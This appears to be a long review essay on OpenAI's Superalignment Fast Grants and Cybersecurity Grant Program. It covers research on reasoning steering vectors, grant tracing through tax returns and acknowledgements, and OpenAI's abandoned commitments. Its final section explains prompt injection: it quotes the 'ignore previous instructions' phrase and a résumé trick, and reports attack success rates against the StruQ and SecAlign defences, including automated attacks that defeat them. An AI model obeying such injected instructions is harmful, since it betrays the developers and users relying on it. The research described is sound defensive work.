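Venhoff and colleagues measured how often each habit appeared, not whether it helped. A model that backtracks more might solve more problems, or it might just waste time. They also used GPT-4o both to find examples of backtracking and to judge the results, and they report that it sometimes mislabelled passages. If GPT-4o tended to count any sentence beginning with "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that only made the model write "Wait" more often would look like a success.

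They left open whether the findings would hold for models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, rather than by imitating another model's reasoning. The next paper compares the two training methods.

#### What reasoning training adds

Developers usually make a thinking model by further training a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training teaches the model new ways to reason, or whether the base model can already check its work or set itself a subgoal and only needs to learn when to do so.

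To find out, they built a hybrid out of the two models. They first used a sparse autoencoder to sort the thinking model's sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step, then trained a steering vector for each kind in the base model. The hybrid writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. The base model and the thinking model both predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid uses that token.
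2. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies which kind of reasoning step is most active in the thinking model.
3. The researchers add the vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

If the base model can already perform the steps, prompting it at the right moments should make it nearly as good as the thinking model. The measure is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes, calculated the same way as the "performance gap recovered" in OpenAI's 2023 paper. For example, on 500 competition mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% and a thinking model made from it by reinforcement learning scored 95.8%. The hybrid scored 81.8%, closing 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap, or about 60%.

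The version of the paper published in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, covers nine pairs of models. Hybrids based on thinking models trained by reinforcement learning closed about 76% of the gap on average. The abstract's figure for thinking models trained by imitation is 11%, but that average seems to include QwQ-32B, which was trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The average for the four models trained only by imitation is about 8.5%.

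The fairest comparison is between the three largest thinking models, since all of them started from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Thinking model | Further training | Gap closed, school maths (GSM8K) | Gap closed, competition maths (MATH500) | Gap closed, competition maths (another 1,000 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
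| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas imitating another model gives it new ones. Reinforcement learning works with whatever the model already produces, but imitation may require copying ways of reasoning the model never had.

They tested the method by disabling parts of it in two of the hybrids based on reinforcement learning, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The full method closed about 77% of the gap in both. Choosing the kind of reasoning step at random closed only 20% to 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same size made the hybrids perform worse than the base models. The method therefore depends on both the vectors' directions and the choice of vector at each step.

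I think the comparison between the two kinds of training is more convincing than the claim in the title. The small models raise the 76% average considerably. On the two sets of competition problems, the hybrids with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters closed between 49% and 60% of the gap, compared with 83% to 107% for the two smaller ones. A hybrid exceeds 100% when it outscores the thinking model, which is easier when the gap is only ten points. About half of what reinforcement learning added to the larger models on harder problems therefore remains unexplained.

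The hybrid also relies on the thinking model at every token, and the researchers trained the vectors to make the base model predict what the thinking model would write. The vectors may therefore add abilities instead of drawing out ones the base model already had. Venhoff and colleagues reply that a handful of vectors, applied to only 5% to 12% of tokens in these hybrids, couldn't contain enough information to produce the right answers. This is a good argument that the vectors don't contain answers to particular problems, but a weaker one that they add no general skill.

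The researchers acknowledge that the figures for imitation may also be low because their method of training vectors works badly on those models. All the tests are in mathematics, so the results may not extend to reasoning about other subjects.

Venhoff and colleagues cite related findings from two other groups. Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies patterns from a model's original training, and Ward and colleagues recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance with very small changes to a base model. Venhoff and colleagues also cite Gandhi and colleagues for the opposing hypothesis, that thinking models acquire entirely new abilities. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning, cites the earlier steering work as an example of using vectors to amplify reasoning-like behaviour. That citation shows other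 researchers found the work useful, but it isn't a replication.

If the conclusion is right, it's relevant to superalignment because it suggests that base models already have quite a few of the abilities that weak supervision is supposed to draw out. It also suggests that developers could look for some of a thinking model's abilities in the base model, before reasoning training begins. Venhoff and colleagues did not test either idea.

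### How much of this work the grants paid for

The Oxford award is the most likely to have led to research that would not have happened otherwise. It was meant to fund one student's doctorate on an agenda he had largely designed, and without it he might have had to find other money or choose another subject.

The claim is weaker for each individual paper. *Base Models Know How to Reason* acknowledges support from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors, but its acknowledgements don't mention OpenAI. Iván Arcuschin, who shares first authorship with Venhoff but worked elsewhere, did the engineering and research on the evaluation metrics and much of the writing. OpenAI may have paid for Venhoff's time as a student and MATS for most of the rest, but the paper doesn't break down its funding.

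The timing also makes it unclear whether the grant funded *SAGE*. Its four authors are the same four people Oxford named as the research team, and it appeared in October 2024, a month before Oxford announced the grant. If OpenAI answered applicants by mid-March as promised, the grant could have paid for most of the work. If Oxford announced the grant soon after winning it, the group was probably doing the work anyway.

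Lang and his coauthors almost certainly began their project without OpenAI's money. Their paper appeared in May 2024, about a month after the first Fast Grants payments were due, and new theorems and experiments usually take longer than that. They also acknowledge several National Science Foundation grants and a doctoral fellowship for Lang. The Fast Grant may have helped them finish the paper, or it may have mainly supported their later work.

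OpenAI's contribution to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* was probably smaller still. Nine of its authors acknowledge funding, from at least eleven sources, and only RS mentions OpenAI. The Fast Grants were also for technical alignment research, which is a fairly different subject. Most likely, the grant supported RS in general, and RS spent part of the funded time on this paper. It would be misleading to count the paper as a result of the programme in the same sense as Venhoff's doctoral work.

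The public evidence about Meng's and Ho's grants consists of announcements of what they planned to study. Both work on machine learning more broadly, so a later paper by either on imperfect labels could have come from the grant or from their other research. Only an acknowledgement in the paper or a statement from the researcher would show which.

### The limits of tracing grants through acknowledgements

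These few examples show how easily a search of acknowledgements can go wrong. Searching the text of papers for the exact phrase "Superalignment Fast Grant" would miss Lang and his coauthors, who put quotation marks around the first two words, and RS, who left out "Fast". A search for "OpenAI" alone would find both, but also a huge number of papers that only used OpenAI's models. *Base Models Know How to Reason* would not turn up in any search for OpenAI in the acknowledgements, and its connection to the programme is visible only because Oxford's press office named the student.

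A count of papers that mention the grant would also err in the other direction. It would give *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* the same weight as a paper that a grantee wrote full-time on OpenAI's money, and it would favour researchers with many coauthors, whose names go on more papers.

A better search would look for looser phrases in papers published since early 2024, add the names from university announcements, and then ask each researcher how much they received and which work it paid for. This would take a few weeks and would still miss people who never replied. OpenAI could compile the list much faster. It already has most of the information if grantees sent the progress emails and final write-ups it asked for.

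## What happened to the Superalignment promises after the team was dissolved

OpenAI's nonprofit listed some of the grantees in its tax return for 2024. It reported 14 grants for superalignment research to 13 American institutions, totalling $4,927,000. The nonprofit therefore paid about 49% of the promised $10 million in the same year that OpenAI dissolved the team behind the programme. There is much less evidence about the rest of the money.

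### The order of events in 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February | Applications close |
| 17 March | OpenAI's own deadline for answering applicants |
| April | OpenAI dismisses Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped set up the programme |
| Mid-April | First payments due, if OpenAI kept to its timetable |
| May | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave, and OpenAI dissolves the team |
| September and November | Universities announce awards |

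At least some awards survived the team's dissolution. Six months later, on 13 November, the University of Oxford wrote that its grant "will fund" a student's doctorate, and a university is unlikely to announce a grant that the funder has withdrawn.

The order of events doesn't show that OpenAI chose any grantees after May. If it answered applicants on time, it had made its choices two months before it dissolved the team, and the universities were slow to publicise the grants. Oxford and OpenAI may instead have spent the summer negotiating the grant agreement, in which case somebody at OpenAI was still running the programme. Oxford's article doesn't give the date of the award.

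OpenAI's tax return shows that money arrived for two of the announced grants, which the announcements alone don't establish. The University of Virginia announced $200,000 and Washington University in St. Louis announced $133,000. OpenAI listed exactly these sums, so it seems to have paid both grants in full within the year. The match also makes it nearly certain that the Washington University award was a Fast Grant, although the university did not link it to any programme.

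An organisation can record a grant as an expense before it sends the money, so the nonprofit's balance sheet matters too. Its cash fell from $20.7 million to $14.1 million during 2024. It left the line for grants payable blank, and it owed suppliers and others a total of $571,971. Even if all of that was unpaid Superalignment grants, the nonprofit had paid out at least $4.35 million by the end of December. The return doesn't break payments down by month, so the nonprofit could have made them before or after the team was dissolved.

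### Who was left to run the programme

OpenAI credited 18 people on the grant announcement, without giving their roles. At least three of them, Aschenbrenner, Sutskever and Leike, had left by the end of May 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that Leike wrote when he left that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Sutskever's pay in the tax returns fits this timing. His base pay was $300,000 in 2023 and $108,149 in 2024, and the 2024 amount equals about four and a third months' pay at the 2023 rate.

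They also show a drop in pay for Chris Clark, another of the 18, who was the nonprofit's treasurer and secretary. His combined base pay from the nonprofit and the company fell from $375,000 in 2023 to $179,417 in 2024. He may have left or reduced his hours around the middle of 2024, although a change of role could also explain the drop. Clark is the most visible link between the people who launched the programme and the organisation that paid for much of it.

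Only three or four people out of 18 were affected, but they included both leaders of the team and one of the programme's organisers. The nonprofit could not take over their work. It had one employee in 2024 and spent only about $165,000 on everything other than grants, nearly half of it on accounting. Only someone at the company could read the grantees' progress emails or discuss research with them.

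Later reorganisations can't have helped. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor. That team had lasted 16 months, so it must have started around October 2024, about five months after Superalignment ended. Neither team was necessarily involved in the grants, but a student who began a doctorate on a Fast Grant in 2024 could easily still have been working on it when the last of the three teams closed.

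### The grants in the tax returns

These are the safety-related grants that OpenAI listed for 2024, with their stated purposes:

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | AI Safety Fund |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 | Superalignment research |
| Stanford University | $524,000 | Superalignment research |
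| Harvard University | $518,000 | Superalignment research |
| Princeton University | $420,000 | Superalignment research |
| Center for AI Safety | $333,333 | Research to ensure AI safety |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 | Superalignment research |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 | Superalignment research |
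| University of Michigan | $170,000 | Superalignment research |
| Cornell University | $150,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 | Superalignment research |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Michigan (second grant) | $102,000 | Superalignment research |

Every Superalignment grant in the table falls within the advertised range of $100,000 to $2 million. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received 39% of the money. OpenAI had also invited nonprofits to apply, and it funded at least one, EleutherAI, which develops open language models. EleutherAI is the only recipient that isn't a university or research institute.

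The $150,000 grants to Cornell and Pennsylvania are the same size as a student fellowship. OpenAI may have paid some fellowships through universities, even though it had hoped to give students their computing money directly. The grants could equally be ordinary ones that happened to be for the same amount.

The 16 grants total $6,260,333, or 82% of everything the nonprofit gave away in 2024. The rest went to projects on education, farming, economic opportunity and similar subjects.

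OpenAI listed no Superalignment grants in its return for 2023, unsurprisingly, since the programme opened in mid-December. Most of its AI research grants that year funded experiments in which groups of ordinary people help decide what rules AI systems should follow.

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $333,333 | Research to ensure AI safety |
| Duke University | $333,333 | Research on AI morality |
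| Harvard College | $110,000 | Democratic inputs |
| University of Illinois Foundation | $110,000 | "Inclusive.AI" |
| University of Michigan | $110,000 | Democratic processes |
| University of Washington | $108,000 | Democratic inputs |
| Energize AI | $106,000 | Democratic inputs |
| One individual in the United States | $106,000 | Research grants for AI systems |
| Institute for Meaning Alignment | $104,000 | Democratic fine-tuning |
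| AI to Benefit People | $100,000 | Democratic inputs |
| Two organisations in Europe | $182,000 | AI research |
| Two organisations in East Asia | $106,000 | AI research |
| One individual in East Asia | $38,046 | Democratic inputs |

The return omits the foreign recipients' names. OpenAI's note on how it monitors foreign grants mentions only the experiments in public input, so the four grants labelled "AI research" probably funded those experiments too.

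The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is the only organization that received a safety-related grant for the same purpose and amount in both years. The two payments, each a third of a million dollars, look like instalments of a $1 million grant spread over three years. If so, the third was probably due in 2025, because the nonprofit's grants for 2022 could not have included it.

Kindora, a website that profiles funders, dates these Superalignment grants a year too late. It lists them under 2025, which would suggest that the nonprofit was still paying them a year after the team was dissolved, but the grant amounts and financial totals match those in the nonprofit's 2024 return. Kindora also lists the 2023 grants a year late.

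### Where the other half could be

OpenAI's nonprofit received $5,023,159 in contributions in 2023, the year the programme began, and paid out nearly as much, $4,927,000, in Superalignment grants the year after. OpenAI filled in only one entry on the schedule for large contributors and withheld the name and amount, so it looks as if one donor gave about $5 million. The single entry and the similar sums make it more likely that the donor was Eric Schmidt.

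However, OpenAI reported no "net assets with donor restrictions" at the end of 2023, when it could not have spent any of the Fast Grants money. A nonprofit normally uses that category for unspent money that a donor gave for a specific purpose. Schmidt may have given the money without a formal restriction, or the similarity between the two sums may be a coincidence.

If Schmidt was the donor, the half of the programme that the public can trace is roughly the half he funded, and nobody outside OpenAI can trace the company's own contribution. This division is loose, because the nonprofit already had plenty of its own money and a donor's dollars can't be told apart from the rest. But the company doesn't seem to have given the nonprofit money for these grants. OpenAI answered "no" to the form's question about whether the nonprofit had received gifts or grants from related organisations in 2024.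 It did report that related organisations had reimbursed some of the nonprofit's expenses, but gave no amount.

At least two awards do not appear on the nonprofit's 2024 grant list. The nonprofit made no grants abroad that year, so Oxford's money must have come from the company, come directly from Schmidt, or been paid in a later year. The same probably applies to the grant that Hunter Lang and his coauthors acknowledged in their paper on weak-to-strong generalization, because neither MIT nor Northwestern is on the list.

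In the 2023 tax return, OpenAI reported that its for-profit side had given more than $15 million in grants and API credits to nonprofits, social benefit organisations and research, more than five times what the nonprofit gave away that year. The return doesn't separate cash from credits or name any recipients, so the company could have paid the rest of the Fast Grants itself without those payments showing up in the tax returns.

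Some of the money may also have gone out later. OpenAI had told applicants that it would pay some multi-year grants one year at a time, so a few of the sums in the 2024 table could be first instalments. Any later payments would most likely appear in the nonprofit's 2025 return. Lack of money shouldn't have been an obstacle, as the nonprofit ended 2024 with almost three times the cash it would have needed to pay the missing half by itself.

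A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI awarded well over half of the $10 million, whoever paid it. The University of Virginia counts 50 awards, which is consistent with the University of Oxford's figure of an acceptance rate below 2%. If each of the 14 Superalignment entries in the return is one award, the other 36 are missing. At the advertised minimum of $100,000 each, those 36 would bring the total to about $8.5 million.

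The total would be lower if some entries combine several awards to the same university. It could be as low as about $5.6 million if the large entries consist almost entirely of minimum-sized grants. But OpenAI listed Michigan's two grants separately, which suggests that it didn't usually combine them.

### Checking the promises

| What OpenAI offered or expected | Result |
|---|---|
| $10 million in grants | Kept for $4.9 million, unknown for the rest |
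| Publication of the results | Kept by some grantees, unknown for most |
| A Slack workspace and office hours | Unknown |
| Continuing the student fellowship if it went well | Unknown |

Publication depended mostly on the grantees. Lang and his coauthors have published their results, and so has the Oxford student, Constantin Venhoff, although his papers don't credit the grant. The tax return lists institutions but not researchers or projects, so it's a starting point for searching through acknowledgements but can't show whether the Berkeley or Carnegie Mellon money led to anything.

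OpenAI seems to have had only weak ways to check on grantees. It had asked for quarterly emails, but in the 2024 return it described a looser arrangement, in which the nonprofit "may require" a written agreement or periodic reports, depending on the grantee and the size and type of grant. That language covers all its grants, and the Fast Grants agreements may well have been stricter. But it isn't clear who would have noticed if a professor stopped sending emails after May 2024.

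The Slack workspace and office hours would have been the easiest promises to break without anyone outside finding out. If OpenAI sent the invitations as soon as it chose the grantees, the workspace existed for about two months before OpenAI dissolved the team. Other OpenAI researchers could have kept it going afterwards. Venhoff thanked two Oxford academics for their mentorship in the November announcement, which doesn't mention contact with anyone at OpenAI. A university press office would probably have left out such contact anyway, so the omission is very weak evidence that there was none.

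OpenAI hoped to continue the student fellowship but did not commit to doing so. Students who received their money in April 2024 would have finished in spring 2025, so the 2024 return couldn't show whether OpenAI renewed the programme. The Safety Fellowship that OpenAI announced in April 2026 is a separate pilot lasting less than five months, and is hard to count as a continuation.

In the announcement and the guidance for applicants, OpenAI did not promise to publish a list of grantees, write a final report or hold a second round of ordinary grants. A final report would still have helped other funders learn which of the 50 grants succeeded.

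### The compute pledge

OpenAI's promise of computing power for its own alignment work fared worse than its grants. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team a little over ten months into the 48 months that the 20% pledge was meant to cover. According to Fortune, the team never received anything close to the promised amount.

The pledge was fixed at 20% of OpenAI's compute as of 2023, which is considerably less than The Next Web's description of it as 20% of the company's compute suggests. As OpenAI's compute grew, the pledge became easier to honour each year. It would have competed most with training new models and serving customers in the first year, and by Fortune's account OpenAI fell short that year.

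The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it can still meet the pledge through alignment work by other teams. Outsiders would find this very hard to check. The Superalignment team's members at least knew how much compute they were getting. Once the work is spread across the company, the amount depends on what OpenAI counts as alignment, which could include much of its ordinary work on making products behave well. If Fortune's reporting is right, OpenAI did not keep its pledge to the team. It is unknown whether OpenAI has since used the promised amount of compute on the problem.

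### The New Yorker's report and the word "safely"

On 6 April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to The Next Web, they reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its tax filings, and deleted the word "safely" from its mission statement in those filings.

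The filings support the claims about wording, though the change is narrower than it may sound. It appears in a single box on the first page of Form 990, where a nonprofit briefly describes its "mission or most significant activities". For 2023, OpenAI wrote there that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that it aimed to deploy "safe AI technology". For 2024, it wrote only that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, leaving out both safety and the phrase about financial return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the company completed its restructuring.

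Safety is still prominent elsewhere in the same return, in a longer description of the year's work. OpenAI mentions its support for alignment and safety research there and ends with the aim of developing "safe, effective, and productive" AI. It also lists the Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024 to oversee how it develops and releases models, as an achievement. It does not mention there that it dissolved the Superalignment team the same month.

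The nonprofit's payments for technical safety research and the AI Safety Fund rose from $333,333 in 2023 to $6.26 million in 2024. The word missing from its mission statement therefore doesn't prove that it had stopped funding safety. But most of that money came from a programme OpenAI announced in 2023, so it is poor evidence of the organisation's priorities when Altman signed the return two years later.

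The magazine's reporters had asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity. A company representative asked what they meant by the term, then told them, "That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI had not publicly answered the magazine's specific claims when The Next Web wrote about them.

The remark is weak evidence of company policy, since it came from one spokesperson, who may have been objecting to the term. Still, it contrasts sharply with the Fast Grants announcement of December 2023, in which OpenAI called controlling AI systems much smarter than people "one of the most important unsolved technical problems in the world".

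## The Cybersecurity Grant Program

OpenAI announced the Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023, a month before it set up the Superalignment team, and the programme has outlasted that team. It began as a $1 million fund for almost anyone with a good idea for using AI in computer defence. In April 2026 OpenAI was still giving out credits under the same name, but the offer was now $10 million in credits for security teams with a proven record.

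### The offer

When OpenAI launched the programme, it argued that defenders have an advantage because they can cooperate, and that AI could help them do so, even though security specialists often complain that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. OpenAI also wanted to find ways of measuring how good AI models are at cybersecurity.

Applicants could send a proposal at any time. OpenAI made awards in increments of $10,000, in credits or cash, so the smallest was a tenth of the smallest Fast Grant. The program strongly preferred practical tools and methods and listed 16 ideas, including automatic patching of vulnerabilities, help for developers moving code to safer programming languages, and honeypots (decoy systems that lure attackers).

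OpenAI would not consider offensive projects. Offence and defence are hard to separate in security, because testing a defence usually means attacking it. In red-teaming, for example, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. OpenAI evidently counted this as defence, since one of the projects it later named, at MIT, was about automating red-teaming.

OpenAI also expected applicants to intend to license or distribute their work for the widest possible public benefit, and it gave priority to those with a clear plan for this.

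### The terms

Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), applicants kept all the intellectual property in their proposals. The terms have no clause about who owns the results, so OpenAI doesn't appear to have gained any claim to them. Recipients could spend the money only on the approved project and could not sell credits or exchange them for cash.

OpenAI could accept or reject any proposal at its discretion, and could change the terms at any time by posting new ones on its website. It could remove a recipient from the program if it decided that their involvement exposed anyone to a risk of liability or harm. If OpenAI caused a recipient direct losses, it would owe at most the amount of the grant or $50, whichever was greater. Terms like these are fairly ordinary for a company's online form, and few people would hire a lawyer to negotiate a $10,000 grant.

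Under the publicity clause, all participants agreed to let OpenAI use their name, project title, website and a short project description in its promotional material. OpenAI therefore had permission to publish a full list of recipients, but it has named only some of them.

The terms do not require recipients to publish results or report back. Applicants had to intend a public benefit, and OpenAI could consider it when choosing among them, but a recipient who published nothing would not clearly have broken any rule. OpenAI may have agreed further conditions with individual recipients, since the terms allow signed amendments. The Fast Grants had stricter written terms, which required quarterly emails and a final write-up.

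Legal notices under the programme go to OpenAI OpCo, LLC, part of OpenAI's for-profit side, so that company probably paid for the grants. This would explain why none of the safety-related grants in the nonprofit's tax returns is labelled as cybersecurity.

### How many grants, and how much money

OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported in June of that year that the program had received more than 600 applications. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reported the following March that the company had reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects. Interest seems to have held up well, with roughly 50 applications a month in the first year and only slightly fewer after that.

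The success rate was therefore just under 2.8%, compared with about 1.9% for the Fast Grants. OpenAI has not published the total it paid, the size of any award or the split between cash and credits.

If OpenAI spent the whole $1 million on the 28 projects, the average award was about $35,700. Grants came in increments of $10,000, so the projects received at least $280,000 in total. The total is probably between $280,000 and $1 million, unless OpenAI added to the fund without announcing it. OpenAI was still inviting applications in March 2025 and mentioned no new money, so it may well have had some of the original $1 million left after nearly two years.

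Even the upper estimate of $35,700 per award is small by the standards of university research, and less than half of the $75,000 stipend that OpenAI offered a single student under the Superalignment Fellowship. It could pay for part of a student's year or for many model queries, but a laboratory would need other funders to run a whole project. On average, an application was worth at most about $1,000 to its author, compared with about $3,700 for the Fast Grants.

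### The projects OpenAI named

OpenAI described eight of the projects in its June 2024 post, a month after it dissolved the Superalignment team:

| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| David Wagner's lab, University of California, Berkeley | Defending language models against prompt injection |
| Coguard, a company | Using AI to find errors in how software is configured |
| Mithril Security, a company | Running AI models so that even the provider's administrators can't see users' data |
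| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an individual | Training and free tools for investigators, journalists and students |
| Adam Breuer's lab, Dartmouth | Preventing attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data |
| Saad Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini and Ayse Coskun, Boston University | Improving models' ability to find and fix vulnerabilities in code |
| Alvaro Cardenas's group, University of California, Santa Cruz | AI agents that respond to network intruders by themselves |
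| Stephen Moskal, Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly, MIT | Automating red-teaming, and testing agents in hacking exercises |

Five of the eight grants OpenAI has named went to university groups. OpenAI introduced the eight as "a few" of those it had supported, so they are probably the ones it was happiest with. It has not named the other 20 of the 28.

Two recipients had already produced something the public could use. Mithril had built a proof of concept that runs models inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read. It had published its code and a white paper on the design. Bernadett-Shapiro had created a workshop and a starter kit on language models, with an emphasis on training for people who investigate atrocities and for intelligence students at Johns Hopkins University. Both projects fit the public-benefit aim well, though OpenAI didn't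 say how many people used them.

### Prompt injection at Berkeley

Wagner's lab worked on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads so that the model follows them. Suppose a company uses a language model to score job applicants from 1 to 10. The company's instructions and the applicant's résumé reach the model as one piece of text. An applicant can add a line in tiny print telling the model to disregard everything above and answer 10, and the model may well do it.

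*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an old weakness in the telephone system. Early payphones signalled the end of a call by playing a tone on the same line that carried people's voices. A hacker known as Captain Crunch realised he could make free calls by playing the tone himself, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. The lasting solution was to carry signals and voices separately. Database programmers later solved a similar problem in much the same way.

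Language models are harder to fix because they read everything as text. Even if a program labels one part as instructions and another as data, the model has to learn to respect the labels. StruQ does this in two parts, a small program that prepares the input and a special way of training the model:

1. The program receives the developer's instruction and the outside data separately. It joins them using reserved markers, after deleting any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them.
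2. For training, the researchers start from an ordinary dataset in which each example has an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. They leave half the examples alone, so that the model still learns to be useful.
3. In a quarter of the examples, they add an instruction from some other example to the end of the data. The answer stays the same, so it responds only to the original instruction.
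4. In the last quarter, they put a fake answer and imitation markers before the added instruction. Attackers use this trick to make a model treat the first task as finished.
5. They train a base model on all of these examples.

Examples with no data part stay unchanged, since there is nowhere to hide an instruction in them. In all the others, the correct answer doesn't follow any instructions in the data, so the model learns to ignore them. The researchers start from a base model because ordinary instruction training teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear, including in the data.

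To test the method, Chen and colleagues took 208 tasks that came with data, added an instruction to print a particular phrase, and counted how often two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, followed it.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction only | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
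| Fake answer with the real markers, then a new instruction | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Successful entries from a prompt-hacking competition | 52% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Tree-of-Attacks (automated) | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient (automated) | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against StruQ. The researchers also attacked it with markers that looked almost like the real ones. These worked up to 92% of the time on the undefended Llama model and at most 1% of the time on the defended one.

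The defence had very little effect on the quality of the models' answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the defended Llama's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 67.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% before the defence. Mistral's win rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

Simpler defences did much worse. When the researchers told an ordinary Llama model to ignore any instructions in the data, the fake-answer attack still worked 83% of the time. Repeating the original instruction after the data cut this to 39%.

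The defence performs poorly in the last two rows of the table, which cover attacks where a computer searches for wording that works against a particular input. This search takes more than a hundred times as much computing as the handwritten attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which attackers of closed commercial models don't normally have, so it is closer to a worst case than to what most attackers could do. But a defence that fails more than half the time in the worst case isn't secure, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged.

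StruQ also suits only programs where a developer can separate the instruction from the data. It doesn't help with an ordinary chatbot, because people are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions.

#### Stronger defences and stronger attacks

Eight months later, a team from Berkeley and Meta that again included Wagner offered an explanation of StruQ's weakness. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ teaches a model which answer is right but never shows it which answer is wrong. For an attacked input x, StruQ's training minimises

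−log p(right answer | x)

This makes the right answer more probable. But a language model can give a huge number of answers, so making one more probable does little to lower the probability of the answer the attacker wants.

SecAlign trains on both answers. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since this training began. The new method minimises

−log σ(β × (r for the right answer − r for the wrong answer))

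where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the researchers set to 0.1. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens, so the training pushes the wrong answer down as well as the right one up. In one experiment the average log probability of the wrong answer was about −140 after StruQ's training and as low as −300 after SecAlign's.

The change made the automated attacks much less successful. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the strongest attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On a Mistral model, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. StruQ did somewhat better here than in its original tests, probably because the researchers applied it to different starting models.

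These results didn't hold up against a better attack. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) tested both defences with an attack designed around the internal structure of language models, which succeeded up to 70% of the time. They concluded that the defences do not provide the security their creators had claimed. That conclusion is a little harsh on StruQ, whose creators had already reported that the older automated attack succeeded nearly 60% of the time, but the result seriously weakens the case for SecAlign.

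Pandya and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's full weights (its parameters) and knows everything else in the input. They admit that this is often unrealistic. It is less so for open models, whose weights anyone can download. StruQ's results on handwritten attacks are still relevant to a company worried about applicants adding a line to their résumés. A company that lets an agent read strangers' emails and move money has more reason to worry about the worst case.

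Researchers were still working on prompt injection in late 2026. *SecPO* (2026) describes another way to train models against it and cites several newer attacks, including some that use reinforcement learning to find better injections.

#### OpenAI's own version

A few months after the first version of StruQ, OpenAI introduced a defence called the instruction hierarchy and used it in GPT-4o mini. It ranks instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's second and any in outside data last. Chen and colleagues regard it as a generalisation of StruQ with more levels.

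Chen and colleagues tried the simple "ignore previous instructions" attack on GPT-4o mini, and it succeeded only 1% of the time. They couldn't try automated attacks that need access to a model's internals, because OpenAI offers GPT-4o mini only through its API. Pandya and colleagues left the model out of their tests for a similar reason, although they think its defence works on the same principles as the two they broke.

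There is no direct evidence that OpenAI got the idea from a lab it was funding. OpenAI wrote only that Wagner's group was working with it to make models more trustworthy. Separating commands from data is also standard advice in computer security, so OpenAI's researchers could have arrived at it on their own. If the idea did come from the lab, it could easily be the programme's most important result, because the defence went into a product with a huge number of users.

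#### Which papers to count

Two papers on prompt injection, *StruQ* and *PromptShield* (2025), credit OpenAI as a funder. *PromptShield* presents a detector meant to catch injections before they do harm. It probably also came from Wagner's lab, since *StruQ* lists all seven of its funders and the same two National Science Foundation grants.

Unlike StruQ, a detector has to avoid false alarms as well as catch attacks. Even one that catches nearly every attack could be useless in practice if it flags too many harmless documents. If an application reads 100,000 harmless documents a day and the detector flags 1% of them, 1,000 documents a day get blocked or need a person to check them.

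SecAlign builds directly on StruQ and shares its first author, but it doesn't count as work funded by the program. SecAlign acknowledges Meta, the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM, but not OpenAI. SecPO's funders don't include OpenAI either.

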